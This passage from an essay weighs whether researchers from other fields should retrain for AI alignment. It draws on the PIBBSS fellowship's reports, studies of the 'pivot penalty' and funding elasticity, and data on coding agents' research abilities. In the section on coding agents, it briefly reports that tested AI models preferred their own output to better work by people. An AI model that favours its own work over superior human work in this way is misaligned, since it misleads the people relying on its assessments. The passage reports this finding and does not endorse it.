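If outsiders who join the field all adopt its existing methods, it gains researchers without the variety it recruited them for. Kidd worried that PIBBSS was drifting this way, from speculative basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He urged it to "embrace the weird" while keeping high academic standards, because other programmes already supported mainstream work.

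Ammann, who had recently stepped down as head of PIBBSS but remained on its board, agreed with much of this but was not entirely happy with what the fellowship had produced in its first two years. She had seen intriguing theories lead nowhere because nothing forced the theorists to make testable predictions. Without feedback from experiments, she argued, theorists can't tell what to work on next or whether they are making progress. She wanted roughly 10 to 15% of a cohort, or two or three people in 20, to be doing experimental machine learning, and would worry about the programme's character above 20%.

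A mentor from mainstream interpretability suggested 10 to 20% for experimental work of all kinds, about half of it in interpretability. The mentor also pointed out that PIBBSS could admit people whom more selective programmes would turn away, and that the most competent tenth of applicants usually isn't the most varied tenth. Lucas Teixeira, then research director, preferred theories that researchers can test quickly on current AI systems, but warned that these systems are only stand-ins for future ones. He did not want his own taste to decide the whole programme.

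Ammann seems right about how to do unusual research. Shai's theory, which she gave as an example, is a good one because it was unfamiliar to most alignment researchers and became persuasive once it predicted a shape that anyone could check. She noted, though, that his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them.

Time horizons make the disagreement harder to settle. Kidd thinks the speculative research that PIBBSS supports will matter most if alignment proves unusually difficult or if there is more time than he expects. Someone who moves into alignment because time is short has less reason to spend two years developing an unusual idea, and will be tempted to join whatever team can use them soonest. Short timelines are therefore the strongest argument for moving, but they also make newcomers more likely to do what the field was already doing.

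The 2024 cohort suggests that the drift was real, since half of the twelve projects PIBBSS listed dealt with language models. But researchers who take up a new topic don't always give up their old methods. One of these projects, by Aron Vallinder, used ideas from cultural evolution to study whether language models learn to cooperate, which few people trained only in machine learning would have thought to try. PIBBSS still planned to restore a better balance of research directions in 2025, and described that variety as the programme's usual strength.

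## What the evidence says about the disagreement

Much of the disagreement over whether to stay or retrain is about facts: how much of an outsider's knowledge is useful in alignment, how much a scientist loses by changing topic, and whether skills learned now will still be valuable in a few years. Some evidence exists on each question, mostly from the fellowship's own organisers or from studies of scientists outside AI.

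### How much knowledge carries over

After the first summer, PIBBSS sorted its 18 projects by the area of alignment they aimed to help. Nine dealt with the foundations of intelligent behaviour: four in agent foundations, three on complex systems, and two on digital minds (brain-inspired AI and the moral status of AI systems). PIBBSS judged that roughly half of the nine gained momentum. Another five projects brought ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to the foundations of prosaic alignment. Their results varied more and excited the mentors less, and the successes came mostly from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

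PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher who works on agency already asks questions close to those in agent foundations, so the fellowship only had to steer the philosopher towards the versions that matter for AI. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first decide what in the network corresponds to a gene or a generation. PIBBSS thought that nobody yet understood these correspondences well enough, and that it had not taught fellows enough machine learning to work them out.

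Unfortunately, knowledge from other fields seems to transfer most easily to the areas where it helps least directly. PIBBSS acknowledged that progress in the first group of areas mostly helps later, through better predictions of how AI systems will behave or as an input to other research. Outsiders struggled with prosaic alignment, which is much closer to the systems that companies are building now. An economist who takes well to agent foundations has learned that the work is feasible but still doesn't know whether it's important.

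The link between success and machine-learning knowledge also rests on only a handful of people, because the prosaic group had five projects. The organisers were evaluating their own programme, and fellows who had taught themselves machine learning beforehand may already have been more committed to alignment. PIBBSS still responded to the pattern by planning more teaching and giving more weight to previous experience when choosing fellows for prosaic projects.

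In the final survey of the 2023 round, quoted by Ammann and Nešić, one fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be of no use in interpretability. The fellow also thought that some regularities of biological networks might appear in artificial ones, and that studying the geometry of whole populations of neurons was a promising approach to both kinds of network. This fits Adam Shai's experience, since his theory of prediction carried over to transformers but he had to learn new experimental techniques.

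Mathematical theories don't always apply in full either. Guillaume Corlouer, another 2023 fellow, tested whether singular learning theory, the subject Yevgeny Liokumovich later worked on, describes how models learn in practice. The theory concerns an idealised learner that weighs every possible parameter setting, whereas developers use stochastic gradient descent, which starts from one setting and adjusts it in many small steps. In simulations of very simple models, the theory's predictions held when training moved from an ordinary region of settings into a singular one, but seemed to fail when training got stuck in a singular region.

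A neuroscientist planning to move into interpretability should therefore expect some of their methods not to carry over. Trying a few on a small model is an easy way to find out which ones, and they can do it without resigning.

### What a change of topic costs

The best evidence on cost comes from science in general. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in Nature, measured how far 25.8 million papers lay from their authors' earlier work. They counted how often each journal appeared in the references of a researcher's earlier papers, and did the same for the new paper. If **p** is the list of counts for the earlier papers and **r** the list for the new one, then

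pivot size = 1 − (**r** · **p**) / (|**r**| |**p**|).

The fraction is 1 if both lists cite the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no journal in common. Suppose a neuroscientist has always cited two neuroscience journals equally, and now writes a paper that takes half its references from one of them and half from a machine-learning journal. The pivot size is 0.5. If the new paper cited only machine-learning journals, the pivot size would be 1.

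Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Some of this gap could reflect who changes topic, since researchers whose work is going badly may be quicker to try something else. Comparing papers by the same researcher removes that problem and narrows the gap to about 7.1% for small pivots and 3.2% for large ones.

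The penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also holds across fields, career stages and patterns of collaboration, so having co-authors doesn't reliably protect a newcomer. The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to alignment, because an urgent problem suddenly drew in researchers from many other fields. Papers on COVID-19 were highly cited overall, but authors from more distant fields still did worse than those from nearby ones.

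*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study by Hill and colleagues as supporting the idea that expertise, reputation and professional networks are tied to the old field. A mentor and a reading group could replace some of that, but not a reputation, at least not in three months.

These rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose someone would write the same number of papers either way and cares only about their value for alignment. Retraining pays if

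2.2% × (value of a hit in alignment) > 7.4% × (value of a hit from home).

So a hit in alignment has to be worth roughly 3.4 times as much as a hit in the home discipline (7.4/2.2). The rates for papers by the same researcher are the better guide to one person's decision, and with those it has to be worth about 2.2 times as much (7.1/3.2).

How easily retraining can contribute more to alignment than staying depends on what the person would do in their own discipline. If they would run another study of the visual cortex with no bearing on AI, even a successful one would contribute almost nothing to alignment, so retraining could easily do more. Gabriel Weil's alternative was an article on AI liability that few alignment researchers could have written, so retraining would have had to contribute a lot to be the better choice.

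The calculation also treats the penalty as permanent, which is probably too pessimistic. Pivot size depends on a researcher's own earlier papers, so someone who has published several papers on alignment is no longer pivoting when they write the next one. A researcher who writes ten papers after moving, the first three at the 3.2% hit rate and the other seven at 7.1%, can expect about 0.59 hits, compared with 0.71 from ten papers in their original field. Moving would then break even if an alignment hit were worth 1.2 times as much as a hit in that field. Hill and colleagues' rates don't establish that newcomers recover this quickly. But if they do, retraining looks much better for someone with a decade ahead of them than for someone who expects to finish only three papers before it's too late to matter, which weakens the argument from short timelines.

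Citations are a questionable measure of value here. Most alignment researchers would rather have one uncited result that a company uses to catch a deceptive model than a popular paper that changes nothing. The study leaves out forum posts, where some alignment research first appears, and its measure relies on journals, although much of machine learning appears at conferences. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) published an evaluator's assessment of an earlier draft. The evaluator questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and thought that the draft had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the pattern.

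The penalty can also apply to people who stay in their discipline, because Hill and colleagues measured changes in what researchers cite, not changes of employer or method. Liokumovich kept his post at Toronto, but by this measure a geometer who starts citing work on statistics and neural networks has made a large pivot. Weil probably made a smaller one, because an article on AI liability still cites mostly law journals. Researchers who stay in their discipline will avoid the penalty only if their new topic is close to the literature they already cite.

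### Scientists' own reluctance to move

Scientists are hard to persuade to change topic, as such large drawbacks would suggest. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic medical research, offered money for work on particular topics. He found that it takes substantial funding to get scientists to change direction even slightly. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, both the money on offer and a topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected who applied, but similarity mattered much more.

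Myers estimated the cost of changing a scientist's research direction in an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A shift of one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits these figures, so it is safer to treat them as rough.

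By comparison, a PIBBSS fellow in 2022 tried out a much bigger change for about $9,000. This is consistent with Myers's result, because a summer is only a trial and the people who apply already want to work on AI. Myers estimated what it takes to attract scientists who may be happy where they are. His result is therefore more useful for judging funders' chances of drawing established researchers into alignment than for deciding whether a willing individual should move. It also suggests that funders will have more success if they offer topics close to what people already do, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it asked economists about incentives. Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

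Changing fields might be easier early in a career, since a new graduate has less to leave behind. Xiang and colleagues examined 171,347 PhD applications to a large US research university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words used in published abstracts. The average change was about as large as moving from general physics to astronomy, and moving from psychology to neuroscience was roughly twice as far.

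After allowing for grades and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%, about the same effect as a 0.06-point drop in grade average on a four-point scale. Once enrolled, students who had changed subject took longer to finish, and their graduation rate at any given time was about 11% lower than that of comparable students. But they published about as much as the others and received about as many citations. They were not reliably more likely to be among the most successful students in their year, so the study gives little support to the hope that outsiders, though riskier to admit, have a better chance of exceptional success.

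For someone considering a second doctorate in machine learning, the admission penalty is small enough to ignore, but a slower degree could be a serious problem if time is short. Xiang and colleagues also found that the admission penalty was about three quarters smaller among applicants with a recommender from the new field, although this difference was statistically significant on only two of their three measures of distance. An alignment mentor could presumably write such a recommendation. These findings all come from one university, and the researchers don't claim that changing subject caused the slower graduation. They studied people starting a PhD, so their results may not apply to a 33-year-old postdoc who risks losing an established reputation.

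### Coding agents and the value of retraining

Until recently, an outsider who wanted to run experiments on language models had to become a decent programmer first. AI agents now do much of the programming. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model).

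AI models are weaker at deciding what a result means. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

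Neither company studied people who change fields, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Coding agents make retraining easier by helping a neuroscientist learn enough machine learning to test an idea. They help everyone else too, so the ability to code an experiment is becoming more common and less valuable to employers. A year spent mainly on programming exercises looks less worthwhile than it did in 2022. Both effects favour people who know what is worth testing and can tell whether an experiment has worked.

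This doesn't quite support staying in one's own discipline, because newcomers still have to learn how machine learning experiments go wrong. An evolutionary biologist with excellent judgement about populations may have none about neural networks, where a striking pattern can be an artefact of the analysis. Shai's team guarded against this by shuffling the belief states and checking that the fractal vanished. An agent could have written the code for that check in minutes, but somebody had to see that it was needed. Newcomers probably learn to spot such problems best from people who run machine learning experiments every day.

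The advantage in judgement may not last, either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. By the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The weaknesses Hong described are real, but planning a ten-year career around them would be rash. Since OpenAI's figure for unaided tasks doubled in seven months, someone who begins an eighteen-month course today can only guess which parts of what it teaches will still need a person at the end.

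Agents also make a researcher's workplace more important. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen put the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. A fellow's monthly stipend would cover a day or two at the median rate. A philosopher can work without spending like this, and a neuroscientist can run small experiments for far less. But someone whose research depends on many large experiments will be at a growing disadvantage outside a company unless a grant includes computing resources.

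### What the fellowship's own figures can show

Studies of other scientists are of limited use here, and former PIBBSS fellows should be the most relevant evidence. PIBBSS believed that the 2022 round had a significant counterfactual effect on 12 of its 20 fellows, mainly because many of them had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Some changed their research direction or took new jobs, and PIBBSS also counted three to five lasting collaborations between fellows and mentors. But fellows' earlier unfamiliarity with AI risk doesn't show that the programme changed their careers, and the organisers wrote that it was largely too early to tell whether fellows would stay. A year later, Ammann and Nešić believed that the 2023 round had done better at prompting moves that would not otherwise have happened, but they gave no number.

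Mentors were mostly positive about the fellowship. In 2022, ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey, and eight of those ten said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. PIBBSS reported that in 2024, six out of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at least 7 out of 10, and eight out of nine said they were fairly or somewhat likely to want to mentor again. These ratings are useful because mentoring takes time that alignment researchers could spend on their own work. They are weaker evidence about the fellows' results, since people tend to think well of projects they helped to choose, and the mentors who didn't answer may have been less impressed.

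The most persuasive individual case in the 2024 report is probably that of Agustín Martínez Suñé, who worked on measurable safety guarantees for AI agents. PIBBSS attributed his postdoc offer from a leading university directly to the fellowship, but a strong candidate might have received a similar offer without it.

None of the three reports has a comparison group. In 2022, the applicants who reached the interview stage but didn't become fellows would have been an obvious one. Following them would have shown how many moved into alignment without the programme's help. The organisers presumably picked the stronger candidates, so the comparison would have somewhat overstated how many fellows moved because of the programme, but it would still have set an upper limit on that number.

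The reports also don't compare fellows who went back to their old posts with those who left, or fellows who kept their methods with those who replaced them. They highlight Weil and Liokumovich for one route and Shai and Matthew Clarke for the other, and PIBBSS had good reason to write about all four. Knowing how many of the other fellows who returned to a university were still working on alignment three years later, and how many of those who retrained had found a job, would help a postdoc choose.
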